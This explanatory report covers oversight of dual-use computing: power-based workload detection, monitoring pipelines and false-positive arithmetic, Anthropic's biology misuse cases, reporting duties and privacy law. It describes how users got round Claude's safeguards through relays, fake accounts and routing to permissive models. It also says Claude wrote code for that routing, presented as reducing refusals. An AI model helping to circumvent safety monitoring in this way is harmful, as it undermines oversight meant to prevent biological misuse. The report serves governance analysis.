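An outside inspector may not want to rely on a chip's own readings, because they pass through software that the operator controls. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads, including idling.

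Their classifier separated AI training, the use of a finished model (inference) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not been trained on. Training is recognisable because in each step the model produces an output, the software works out how to improve it, and then the software updates the model's parameters, whereas a finished model only produces outputs. The update depends mainly on the speed of the chip's memory, so it is quieter than the rest of the step and leaves a distinctive mark in the recording.

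All the measurements came from one chip, and all the AI models tested were language models. An inspector would need physical access to each chip and probably a continuous presence at the site. The classifier has no category for biology, so at best it could label the virologist's protein-design job as running a trained AI model.

**Comparing a chip's power use with its declared work.** An inspector could also ask the operator what a chip is doing and check whether its power use fits. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how this might work. The inspector reads the code once, to confirm that it does what the operator says, and records the chip's power use while the code runs. After that, the inspector only monitors the power use for changes.

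Kimpson (2026) tested this idea in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using 23.4 hours of recordings of an H200's supply current. The software learned only from recordings of the chip idling or answering requests, with no examples of training. It still flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods in which the chip was training a model. When Kimpson ran it continuously, it detected all 188 periods of undeclared training, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

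The method depends on a good original recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the system treated almost all idle time as suspicious, which an inspector would soon notice. Other faults made the system miss training without raising an alarm. An inspector can catch some of these faults by running a known training job and seeing whether the system flags it.

This approach is better suited to dual-use research than a general classifier, because it checks whether customers are doing what they said they would do. But the declared work has to be stable. A company that serves one language model all day can provide a useful recording, while a university chip might run a protein model in the morning and a galaxy simulation in the afternoon. Kimpson also used one small AI model on one chip, so the results may not apply to a large data centre.

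A power meter outside a building would be much less intrusive than a probe on every chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange their results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for this rhythm.

The rhythm drifts because every chip has to wait for the slowest one, and a chip may slow down when it overheats. The researchers therefore used a method from sonar that can follow a tone as its frequency changes. In their simulations, a meter that took at least two readings a second could detect at least 96% of ordinary training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

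These results come from a mathematical model of a data centre, not measurements of a real one. Kimpson and colleagues also point out that the meter detects the rhythm rather than the training itself, so another load with a similar cycle could set it off.

Power readings can also help to check the amount of computing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on undeclared computing from a record of the power used. An auditor could compare that limit with the total calculated from a customer's bills, but could not tell from either figure what the computing was for.

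In April 2026, Ansari found no published false-alarm rates for detecting AI training from power use. By November, studies had reported rates for both a single chip and a simulated data centre. Their methods now distinguish training from other work well under test conditions, but none was tested on telling a vaccine project from a weapons project.

### Finding undeclared data centres

Every method described so far requires the overseer to know where the computer is. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines whether electricity companies could find an undeclared group of just 16 H100s. The setting is a hypothetical international agreement under which owners must register any group of chips above a certain size.

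Sixteen of these chips, with their servers, would draw about 16 kilowatts. Cooling would bring the total to about 26 kilowatts, or roughly what 20 American homes use. Parshall therefore thinks a site like this is very unlikely to be in a house, where the load and the extra air conditioning would stand out.

A business could use that much electricity without attracting attention, but most businesses use less at night, while an AI site would run around the clock. Utilities can measure this with the load factor, which is average use divided by peak use. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5. In a sample of 796 buildings that used more than 50 kilowatts on average, only six had a load factor above 0.9. An inspector could reasonably visit every building with a load factor that high.

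Utilities can also compare the electricity going into part of the grid with the total on the customers' meters. If the difference is larger than normal losses, somebody may be using power without a meter. A utility in British Columbia used this method against cannabis growers, who were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

The Canadian example shows that the method can work on a real grid but cannot identify the equipment. Parshall estimates that each cannabis site used 20 to 40 kilowatts, about the same as 16 AI chips, so someone would have to go inside to find out which of the two a site contained.

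Grid data cannot directly reveal a small site that shares a meter with a much larger business. Parshall calculates how many buildings inspectors would need to visit at random to find one. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, completed within two years, would need about 130 sites with 16 chips each. About 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to hide 16 chips. Fewer than 3,000 inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 130 sites within two years, if inspectors always recognised the equipment. The US workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

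A smaller run would be much harder to find. For a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, there would be only 13 sites, and inspectors would need to make about 24,000 visits a year. Training RoseTTAFold took half as many processors as the smallest site Parshall studied would contain. A scientist running a finished protein model on one H100 would use about 1.6 kilowatts including cooling, not much more than an average home.

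Parshall leaves the legal questions aside but notes that American law gives businesses less protection from searches than it gives households. In the past, Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers whose average use was above 3.8 kilowatts, about a seventh of what a 16-chip site would draw.

### Looking inside the simulation

Car designers and weapons designers can use the same commercial software. LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, for example, simulate how materials behave under sudden, violent forces. Engineers use these programs to study car crashes, among other things, but can also use them to simulate explosions.

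The malware fast16 shows how similar the civil and military uses can look. Its oldest parts date from about 2005, but the first public analysis, by the security company SentinelOne, appeared only in April 2026. Symantec's *Fast16* then reported that the malware was almost certainly meant to sabotage nuclear weapons research. It altered the results of simulated detonations in LS-DYNA and AUTODYN so that the people running the simulations would get wrong or confusing answers.

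fast16 had to pick out the right simulations and leave the others alone. It checked values inside the calculation, because the program's name couldn't distinguish a weapons test from a crash test when both would run LS-DYNA. In LS-DYNA, it first checked whether the user had chosen one of three mathematical models for high explosives. This excluded ordinary crash tests, but not simulations of how a building would withstand a bomb.

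fast16 then left the results unchanged until the density of the simulated material reached 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium normally has a density of about 19. According to Symantec, it can reach 30 only when the shock of an implosion compresses it, as happens in a nuclear weapon.

Suppose an overseer had to tell the same two users apart. Both might rent the same number of chips for the same number of hours. The job logs would show the same program, and a fuzzy hash would confirm it. A power recording might identify the type of mathematics, as it did for MINIFE, but that would be the same for both users. During the run, the overseer would have to examine the choice of explosive model, the material and the density.

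The safeguard plans of the supercomputer era told inspectors to check programs, logs and users. They did not mention the values that users entered into an approved program, so they may not have required inspectors to check them. An inspector could have confirmed that a laboratory was running a well-known engineering package without noticing that the values entered were for uranium.

Reading the code would not be enough either, and it is difficult. Copos and Peisert note that analysing a program without running it usually gives an incomplete picture, while analysing it as it runs slows the computer down. Anyone reading the input files also needs to understand the science. Christidis could judge a weather program, but he might not have known which density to worry about in a simulation of metal under pressure.

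Judging by Fast16, software could do some of this work. Fast16 examined simulations automatically and changed their results. A computing centre could in principle openly install a similar check that alerts an inspector instead. The centre would have to update the check for new versions of the simulation software. Fast16 contained 101 rules for recognising pieces of code, covering up to ten versions of the two programs.

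A check like this also needs a value that separates harmful from harmless work. The makers of fast16 could use the density of uranium because almost nobody has a peaceful reason to simulate it at 30 grams per cubic centimetre. No equivalent value is known for protein design. A reviewer who opened the virologist's files would find the structure of an influenza protein and a list of new sequences that might bind to it. Like a content filter, the reviewer would struggle to tell whether any of the sequences was dangerous.

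## Judging a suspicious case and acting on it

A reviewer who cannot tell whether the virologist's sequences are dangerous still has to decide what to do about her account. Leaving it open might help an attacker, but closing it might end a vaccine project. Usually the company or institution that runs the system decides under its own rules.

### From a flag to a decision

Suppose the virologist asks a general AI model which mutations would help influenza escape current antibodies. When OpenAI's monitors block an unsafe answer, they also start an automated review, and a person reviews the case if needed.

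OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the later steps for cases of possible violence. A trained reviewer considers the flagged exchange, the rest of the conversation and any pattern in the user's past behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ask for a more detailed review or decide that the user broke the rules. If the breach is serious enough, OpenAI closes the account and any others the user holds. In a small number of cases, investigators assess the risk against structured criteria and notify the police if they find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

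A company can also take milder steps than a ban. Anthropic warns users whose prompts appear to break its rules, and it can put a whole organisation on hold. OpenAI can question an approved customer of GPT-Rosalind about flagged work. For someone like the virologist, a question may be the easiest way to settle the matter, because she could send her grant number and biosafety approval the same afternoon. But questioning a real attacker also warns them, and they may move to another provider. Questioning works best when the reviewer can check the answer with somebody else, such as the user's university.

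| Step | Who decides | What governs the decision in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Software, at a sensitivity the company chooses | Company policy |
| Review | Company staff | Company policy |
| Warning, question or suspension | Company staff | The company's terms of service |
| Ban | The company | The company's terms of service |
| Report to authorities | The company | Federal law allows it in an emergency but generally does not require it |
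| Appeal | The same company | Company policy |

A cloud provider that notices a strange job on its chips could follow much the same steps, but with less evidence, since it may have only a bill and a job log.

### Why most flags are false

Serious misuse is rare, so even an accurate monitor will mostly flag innocent people. Imagine a service with 100,000 users, of whom 10 are malicious. Its monitor detects 90% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

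- Malicious users flagged: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- Legitimate users flagged: 99,990 × 0.01 = about 1,000
- Chance that a flagged user is malicious: 9 ÷ 1,009 = about 0.9%

If the company banned everyone the monitor flagged, it would ban about 111 innocent users for every malicious one. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many users of a real service are malicious, but the result will be similar whenever misuse is rare.

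Raising the detection rate would hardly help, because a monitor that caught all 10 malicious users would still flag 1,000 innocent ones. Reducing the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% helps much more, because it leaves 9 true flags among about 109. Even then, about 11 of every 12 flagged users are innocent, so a person needs to review each case before anyone loses an account.

Vetting users beforehand makes the service safer but can make each flag less informative. Suppose vetting turns away eight of the ten malicious users and no legitimate ones. The expected number of malicious users who escape detection would fall from 1 to 0.2. However, the monitor would catch only 1.8 malicious users on average, and a reviewer would have to clear more than 500 innocent people for each one caught.

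Vetting also gives the reviewer a stated purpose to check a flag against, as in the three-tier scheme for biological models. Suppose working biologists cause 900 of the 1,000 false positives, and reviewers can clear them all quickly because they know what each biologist is working on. That would leave 9 true flags among about 109, the same result as cutting the monitor's false positive rate tenfold. This assumes that no attacker has invented a convincing project.

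| Situation | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| False-positive rate of 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8.3% |
| Vetting turns away 8 of the 10 malicious users | 1.8 | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| Vetting lets reviewers clear 900 biologists | 9 | 100 | 8.3% |

Companies can also screen exchanges in two stages. Anthropic has used a classifier that needs little compute to screen every exchange, and a more accurate one that needs more compute to examine whatever the first one flags. More false positives are acceptable in the first stage because a flag there leads to a second check instead of a refusal. If the second check kept 90% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones, the original 1,009 flags would fall to about 108. This assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. If both react to any mention of a virus, the second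 will repeat many of the first one's errors.

Test results can make a monitor look better than it is. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which manages the US nuclear stockpile, built a classifier to spot worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic reported that in a test on hundreds of artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and produced no false positives. But a test of that size cannot rule out a troublesome false-positive rate. A monitor that made no mistakes on 300 harmless prompts could still have a true false-positive rate of about 1%, the rate in the example above.

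When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the nuclear classifier wrongly flagged some real conversations that were only about those events. A second system reviewed several flagged conversations together, which gave it enough context to recognise these as harmless.

### Suspicious-activity reports in banking

Banks have dealt with this problem for decades. In 2017, 19 large American banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious-activity reports, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*. Among banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of the reports. If that figure held for all 19 banks, law enforcement followed up on about one alert in 625. Checks against sanctions lists found a median of one true match in 2.5 million.

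The institute represents banks, which would like lighter duties. A report that nobody followed up was also not necessarily wrong, since investigators may have lacked time or found it useful years later. Government figures suggest that such later use is common. Financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime office. Only 11.7% of the investigations that the tax agency's criminal branch opened that year began with a financial report of any kind, but 88.6% of all the investigations it opened had a main subject linked to at least one report.

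Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, takes these figures as evidence of failure. In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (2026), he estimates that the reports started about 275 tax-agency investigations, and argues that investigators should get a warrant when they need someone's records. His estimate leaves out every other agency, so it understates what the reports achieve. He has better support for his claim that the reports mostly help once investigators already suspect someone.

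The same may be true of computing logs. If so, the case for keeping them is stronger than the case for sending every flag to the government.

Banks also get little help in improving their alerts. A bank that files a report typically hears nothing more, according to the American Bankers Association, a trade group. An AI company that reported suspicious biology would have the same difficulty if officials could not tell it whether the report had been useful, perhaps because of secrecy.

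The number of reports that banks file keeps growing. Thomson Reuters says banks tend to file a report rather than risk missing something, and quotes an expert who expects AI to produce more reports but not necessarily better ones. A law that punished AI companies for failing to report, but not for reporting too much, would probably lead them to report when in doubt too.

### Anthropic's five biological cases

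On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published the most detailed public account of how an AI company handles suspicious biology research. It described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, partly because identifying working scientists could expose them to harm.

In May 2026 Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated further because of this combination, even though the classifier had blocked all the exchanges about the application.

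The investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The platform sent its traffic through American servers to hide where it came from, and used a service that kept no record of the content. It sent another company's model the sensitive requests that Claude would refuse. The platform's developers also used Claude outside the no-record service, through resold and fake accounts, which is probably how Anthropic could see so much of what they were building.

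Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays, and shared its findings with government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks it was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists could also still reach Claude through partners that kept no records. The developers then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the developers had presented as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

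**Bird flu.** Also in May, Anthropic discovered a researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher connected from an unsupported region through rented American servers, using an automatically generated email address, and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The work had a credible institutional setting, and the research group probably had access to the viruses. Because classifiers blocked such work on Anthropic's stronger models, the researcher used two of the company's weakest models. Anthropic judged that they had mainly given clerical help with planning and data analysis.

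**Orthopoxviruses.** Another account turned out to be a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Its logins came from proxies that a banned group of fake accounts had also used. One customer had Opus 5, a much more capable model, draft an entire grant application in about an hour. It was about how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable the immune system. The classifier did not block the application because its stated aim was to weaken a virus.

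One researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of venom molecules and a program for improving them, with the stated goal of finding painkillers and other medicines. Another redesigned toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to describe some of the proteins vaguely in progress reports. Both projects had state support. The classifier mostly let this work through, as Anthropic had intended, because its purpose was to stop novices from making known weapons.

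The title of Volz's New York Times article about the report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, makes the safeguards sound more effective than they were. The classifier stopped the original chikungunya requests and kept the bird-flu researcher on weaker models. In the other three cases, Claude had done much of the work before Anthropic closed the accounts.

Anthropic banned the two toxin researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions. A company can establish a user's location much more easily than the user's intent, so this rule let Anthropic act without deciding whether the science was dangerous. The rule would not have applied to a scientist doing the same research in a supported country.

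Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it called "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts. Some had notable dual-use potential, though Anthropic did not say how many. Most appeared to be ordinary civilian science, even though these users were a far more suspicious group than the 100,000 in the worked example.

### What the evidence can support

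Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised". He still found gain-of-function research at a military institution concerning, and the company erred on the side of caution.

Even the scientists may not have known what their work was for. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive. If something similar were true in these cases, a scientist's honest answers could still mislead a reviewer.

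Other experts think the facts fit legitimate research just as well. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, gave Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) several reasons. The pathogens already circulate in parts of the world and threaten public health, so scientists have good reason to study them. A military institute may study infectious diseases to protect its troops, as the US military does. Koblentz said that scientists might have evaded Anthropic's controls to keep a weapons programme secret, or because they wanted the best tool for their work. An expert in AI and biosecurity, who asked not to be named, also thought the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers getting round a regional block.

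Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence who reviewed the report before publication, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. That description goes further than Anthropic's own findings, but Weber's policy argument does not depend on it. He told Volz that Russia, China and North Korea were still developing prohibited biological weapons, and that American companies should therefore deny these models to those countries' researchers. A government could accept this argument and block a whole country's scientists while believing that most of them were harmless.

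The evasion is weak evidence of a weapons programme, because any scientist in a blocked country needs a way round the block, whatever the research is for. The request to keep the proteins vague is somewhat stronger evidence, but a scientist might also be vague to protect unpublished results or follow a funder's secrecy rules. Anthropic had good grounds to close the accounts because the users had broken its regional rules, but it did not have enough evidence to conclude that anyone was building a weapon.

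Koblentz would want to see the researchers' publications, their funding, the institution's affiliations and any evidence that the country had an active weapons programme. Anthropic could look up the publications, but evidence of a secret weapons programme would more likely come from an intelligence agency, which normally cannot see the conversations. Somebody would have to combine the agency's evidence with the conversations.

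### Reporting to the authorities

Anthropic chose to tell the authorities about the chikungunya case. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised the company for catching the attempts and making them public, but pointed out that its efforts were voluntary. He added that no US government policy required developers to evaluate their models for biological risks to national security. According to Gounder, no US law required Anthropic to build the classifier or publish the report.

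In some earlier cases, OpenAI instead suspended users' accounts without notifying investigators, as Lee (2026) reported in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that these users, numbering in the hundreds, had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons the previous summer. OpenAI said that most of the questions concerned poisons, according to Pearl (2026), in *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*.

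*Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) explains that the US Stored Communications Act generally forbids online services to give customers' data to the government. The Act makes an exception when a company believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. In that case, the company may report but does not have to. By contrast, a company must report any child exploitation material it finds, though it has no duty to search for it.

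An emergency exception suits a threat to shoot someone tomorrow better than it suits a research programme that might take years. A grant application to make a virus more dangerous could be far more serious than most threats of violence without being imminent.

The reporting threshold has drawn the most scrutiny over a case unrelated to research. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada who had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the posts, according to Van Dort, and the company banned the account without telling the police. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

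O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, wrote to the Canadian government that reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company's threshold required. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would have reported the account under the new ones. The company had also missed the user's second account until the police released the killer's name. So OpenAI had set the threshold, applied it and later changed it without needing outside approval.

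*OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reports that the province sued OpenAI in September 2026 for failing to notify the authorities. The Korean lawyer Jeong (2026) points out that a court could find the company's threshold either lower or higher than its legal duty of care. He also sees a perverse incentive, because a company that looks for dangerous conversations may face more liability than one that doesn't. He proposes that companies settle in advance who decides and on what criteria, and keep a record that nobody can alter.

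Van Dort would require companies to send serious threats to a tip line, where independent experts would decide whether to involve the police. This could work well for biology if the experts included virologists, since staff at an AI company may not be able to judge a protein design. But the experts would need a test other than whether a threat is imminent, and they would receive a great many false positives. Law professor Michael Geist opposes mandatory police reporting and wants companies to be more open about how they decide (*More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, 2026).

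Canada may settle part of this by law. The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) reports that Bill C-34 would require chatbot companies to have crisis intervention protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. It was still a bill in October 2026, when Department of Justice Canada published *Bill C-34* (2026), an assessment of its effects on constitutional rights.

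The European Union already imposes a duty of this kind. Van Dort notes that its Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to promptly inform the authorities of content that suggests a serious threat to life or safety. But according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), only certain features of Claude's website and app fall under the Act, so the duty may not cover every chatbot conversation.

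### Appeals

A user whom Anthropic has banned can log in and fill out an appeal form, which goes to the company's own safeguards team. The number of bans and successful appeals rose sharply in the first half of 2026, as a comparison with Anthropic's figures for the previous six months shows:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
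| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

These figures cover bans for every reason and do not give a false-positive rate. The holders of more than 96% of banned accounts never appealed. Many were probably running fake accounts in bulk and had little reason to appeal, but some may have been legitimate users who gave up. Even so, 42,000 reversals in six months are too many to treat mistaken bans as rare.

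If Anthropic banned the virologist by mistake, she could still log in to export her data, but the company might withhold some of it depending on the violation. For a suspected biological violation, the withheld data could include the work she needed. The proposal for controlling pathogen data would give researchers an independent appeal and fixed deadlines for decisions. Anthropic offers neither on its appeals page, where it warns that replies are taking longer than usual.

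An appeal would also do little for the toxin researchers. Even if they could prove they were working on painkillers, they would still have used Claude from a region where Anthropic does not allow it.

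## Protecting privacy while monitoring

Monitoring a computer collects information about everyone whose work runs on it, though most of them will never lose an account. A rival who saw a virologist's unpublished designs could publish or patent them first. A hospital that trains a model on patients' genomes has to protect people who may not know the computer exists. A drug company may want to hide which diseases it is working on. Usage records can also reveal a scientist's interests and collaborators.

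### What metadata can reveal

An overseer can leave people's files alone and look only at metadata, but this may still give the research away. Here is an invented set of records for the virologist's account:

| Record | What a reader could infer |
|---|---|
| The account belongs to an influenza laboratory | The subject of the research |
| In March, the account downloads a large file from a protein-design tool's website | The laboratory has started designing proteins |
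| Eight chips run every night for three weeks | It is producing many candidates |
| Someone logs in from a vaccine company's network | It has a commercial partner |
| The company pays the next bill | The partner is funding the work |
| A small file goes to a DNA supplier, and the nightly jobs stop | The team has chosen its best candidates and is about to test them |

A competitor with these six records could infer the project's subject, method, partner and timing without seeing any protein sequences. Some of those inferences could be wrong. The login might have come from a former student who now works at the company, and an official who mistook it for a sign of a secret partnership could cause the virologist a lot of trouble.

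### Constitutional limits in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. Police generally need a warrant to search a place for evidence of a crime, and a judge may issue one only if there is probable cause to expect evidence there. The amendment applies to the government and anyone acting for it, so a cloud company that reviews its own logs for its own reasons does not need a warrant.

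For decades the amendment gave little protection to records that customers shared with a business. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, and in 1979 that a telephone customer had none in the numbers he dialled. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. If it applied fully to cloud computing, the government could ask for almost anything the virologist had stored on a rented machine without a constitutional objection.

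The Court narrowed the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which concerned seven days of location records from a robbery suspect's mobile phone company. It treated these records differently from cheques because they revealed far more about a person's life and because the suspect had not really chosen to share them, since carrying a phone is part of modern life.

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police investigating a robbery at a credit union had obtained a warrant for Google's records of every phone nearby. The government argued that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, noting that the data had shown people's trips to private homes, a school and a hospital. It also compared the records to emails and documents that a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they are stored on Google's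 servers.

That comparison matters more for researchers than the ruling on phones. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) concludes that the ruling prepares the way for constitutional protection of many kinds of personal data in the cloud, but that the third-party doctrine survives. A court is more likely to protect material that users treat as their own or that reveals their personal activities. The virologist's designs seem to be material of the first kind, but her monthly total of chip-hours looks much more like a list of dialled numbers, which the third-party doctrine leaves unprotected.

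### The Stored Communications Act

Congress has added protections that do not depend on how a court reads the Constitution. Under the Stored Communications Act, which is part of the U.S. Code, investigators need stronger legal grounds for more revealing information:

| What investigators want from a cloud company | What they need | Must they tell the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, session times, types of service used, network address and payment details | A subpoena, which does not need a judge's approval | No |
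| Other records, such as how many chips a job used | A court order or a warrant | No |
| The contents of stored files | A warrant, or a subpoena or court order with notice to the customer | Not if they have a warrant |

To get the court order, investigators must offer "specific and articulable facts" showing that the records are relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. They can sometimes delay telling a customer about a request for files.

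The Act gives the least protection to some of the most useful metadata. In the invented example, a subpoena could produce the login from the vaccine company and the company's payment, which together would reveal the partnership.

The rules for files cover material that a company holds only to provide storage or processing, and only if the company has no right to read it for other services. A provider that gave itself broad rights to inspect customers' files might therefore weaken the files' legal protection.

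The Act may not cover a university's own supercomputer. Its rules on remote computing apply to services offered to the public, and a machine that serves only the university's staff and students probably isn't offered to the public. The university could still cite the Constitution or its own policies to resist a request.

### A request for the university's records

Suppose US investigators ask a cloud company for all records of a university's protein-design work over the past three years. They can get the account holder's details and session times with a subpoena. To learn how many chips each job used, they must convince a judge that the records bear on an actual investigation. A general wish to know who is designing proteins would not be enough.

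The designs themselves are harder to get. The Act's text would allow a subpoena if the investigators told the university first, but after *Chatrie* a court might well require a warrant. Designing a protein is not normally a crime, so the investigators would need other evidence, such as messages about making a weapon.

Investigators might ask a company to search its records for every customer who had run a particular protein-design program. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* describes requests for anyone who matches a pattern as an open question after *Chatrie*. Courts had already disagreed about whether investigators need a warrant to identify everyone who searched for certain words. A Colorado case in 2023 required one, and a Pennsylvania case in 2025 did not. A request for every user of a program would expose many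 more innocent scientists than a request about a single university.

The *Chatrie* warrant was meant to limit this kind of exposure. Google first supplied records without names, the police narrowed the list, and Google then identified three people. But according to WilmerHale, the police first asked for further data on all 19 phones and settled for nine only because Google insisted. Two justices would have ruled the search unlawful because no judge approved the later steps. A cloud company could use the same procedure for protein-design jobs, with a judge deciding when it must supply the names.

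If the same request were made in the European Union, the main privacy law would be the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers information about identifiable living people. That includes the virologist's name, logins and network address, but not the sequence of a viral protein, however secret. The university would have to rely on contracts and trade-secret law to protect the sequence. Human genetic data get extra protection under the GDPR.

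The cloud company needs a lawful basis for handing over personal data. The GDPR lists six, including consent, a contract, a legal obligation and legitimate interests. A legal obligation counts only if it comes from the law of the EU or a member state, so an American subpoena does not qualify by itself.

Handing over the data must also be necessary for the purpose, and the company must share only what that purpose requires, a principle known as data minimisation. If investigators want to know who used the virologist's account on two nights in May, the company should not send three years of records for the entire laboratory. The company normally acts on the university's instructions for the files the university stores, and would have to consult the university about them unless the law forbade consultation.

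The GDPR does not apply to a government's own national security work, where concern about a weapons programme might well begin. The company that supplies the data usually still has to comply with it.

US law can require an American cloud company to hand over data that it controls in Europe, while the GDPR restricts the transfer. Congress acknowledged this conflict in a finding printed in the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, and proposed international agreements to resolve it. Where such an agreement exists, the company has 14 days to ask an American court to cancel or change an order for a foreign customer's files. The court weighs the interests of both countries and the penalties the company might face.

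### Collecting and keeping less

A provider cannot leak or hand over records it never collected, whereas legal protection depends on enforcement. The provider can limit collection to what the overseer needs to know. To identify customers who have used more than a certain amount of computing, for example, it needs only each customer's number of chips and hours. It can store names separately so that the analyst sees only account numbers, then delete the details after a fixed period and keep the totals.

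The overseer still learns who the largest users are. Everyone has to trust the provider to delete data as promised, and an outsider can check this only by inspecting the provider's systems and backups.

Google limited its records in this way in July 2025, when it moved location histories from its servers to users' devices. More than 500 million people had turned on the location service. Google says it can no longer answer warrants like the one in *Chatrie*. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that the company received 982 such warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. A cloud company could not go as far as Google because it needs usage records to bill customers.

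Deletion also makes it harder to investigate an incident that nobody notices for months. American investigators can order a company to preserve existing records for 90 days while they seek a court order, and can extend this once, but they cannot recover records that the company has already deleted.

### Checks that report only yes or no

Software can examine a customer's work and report to the overseer only whether it broke a rule. The two sides first agree on the rule, such as a list of hazardous sequences. The provider then runs the check on its own machines, and a person sees the work only if the check finds a violation.

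*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of privacy-protecting monitoring for cloud companies that host AI models. Software would keep and inspect logs only when a very precise classifier detected signs of a specific misuse, such as developing a pathogen. A sudden rise in the customer's computing could serve as a second signal. If both signals appeared, a person could read selected logs, unless the activity fitted the known purpose of a verified user.

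For most customers, the overseer would learn only that the software had found nothing. A reviewer might see much of the private work of flagged customers, most of whom would be innocent. Customers would have to trust the people who wrote the software's search rule, since a small change to it could turn a search for dangerous viruses into a search for a company's trade secrets.

A less intrusive option is to monitor users' behaviour without inspecting content. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* suggests looking for a sudden increase in downloads, especially shortly before someone leaves an institution, or a login from an unexpected country. Such a check could reveal a stolen password, but not whether a normal-looking job was dangerous. It also needs a record of normal behaviour for comparison, which research databases generally lack.

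Companies already widely use automated checks on material they can read. DNA suppliers use them to decide which orders need human review, and AI companies use them on conversations. Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring content on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially workable when customers rent machines and run their own software.

The constitutional position is uncertain too. The Court held in *Chatrie* that whether something is a search does not depend on what it finds. If the government required providers to scan every customer's files, a court might therefore treat each scan as a search, even if it found nothing. The Court has been more lenient about sniffer dogs at traffic stops because they reveal only illegal drugs. Protein sequences are usually legal to possess, so that reasoning may not extend to scans for them.

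### Confidential computing

Confidential computing can hide the virologist's work from the cloud company while its chips process it:

1. She encrypts her data before sending it, and keeps the key.
2. The processor sets up a protected area that other programs and the provider's staff cannot read.
3. It sends her a signed description of the code in that area, and she checks the signature against one from the chip's manufacturer.
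4. If the code is the version she expected, she releases the key.
5. The processor decrypts the data only inside the protected area and encrypts the results before they leave.

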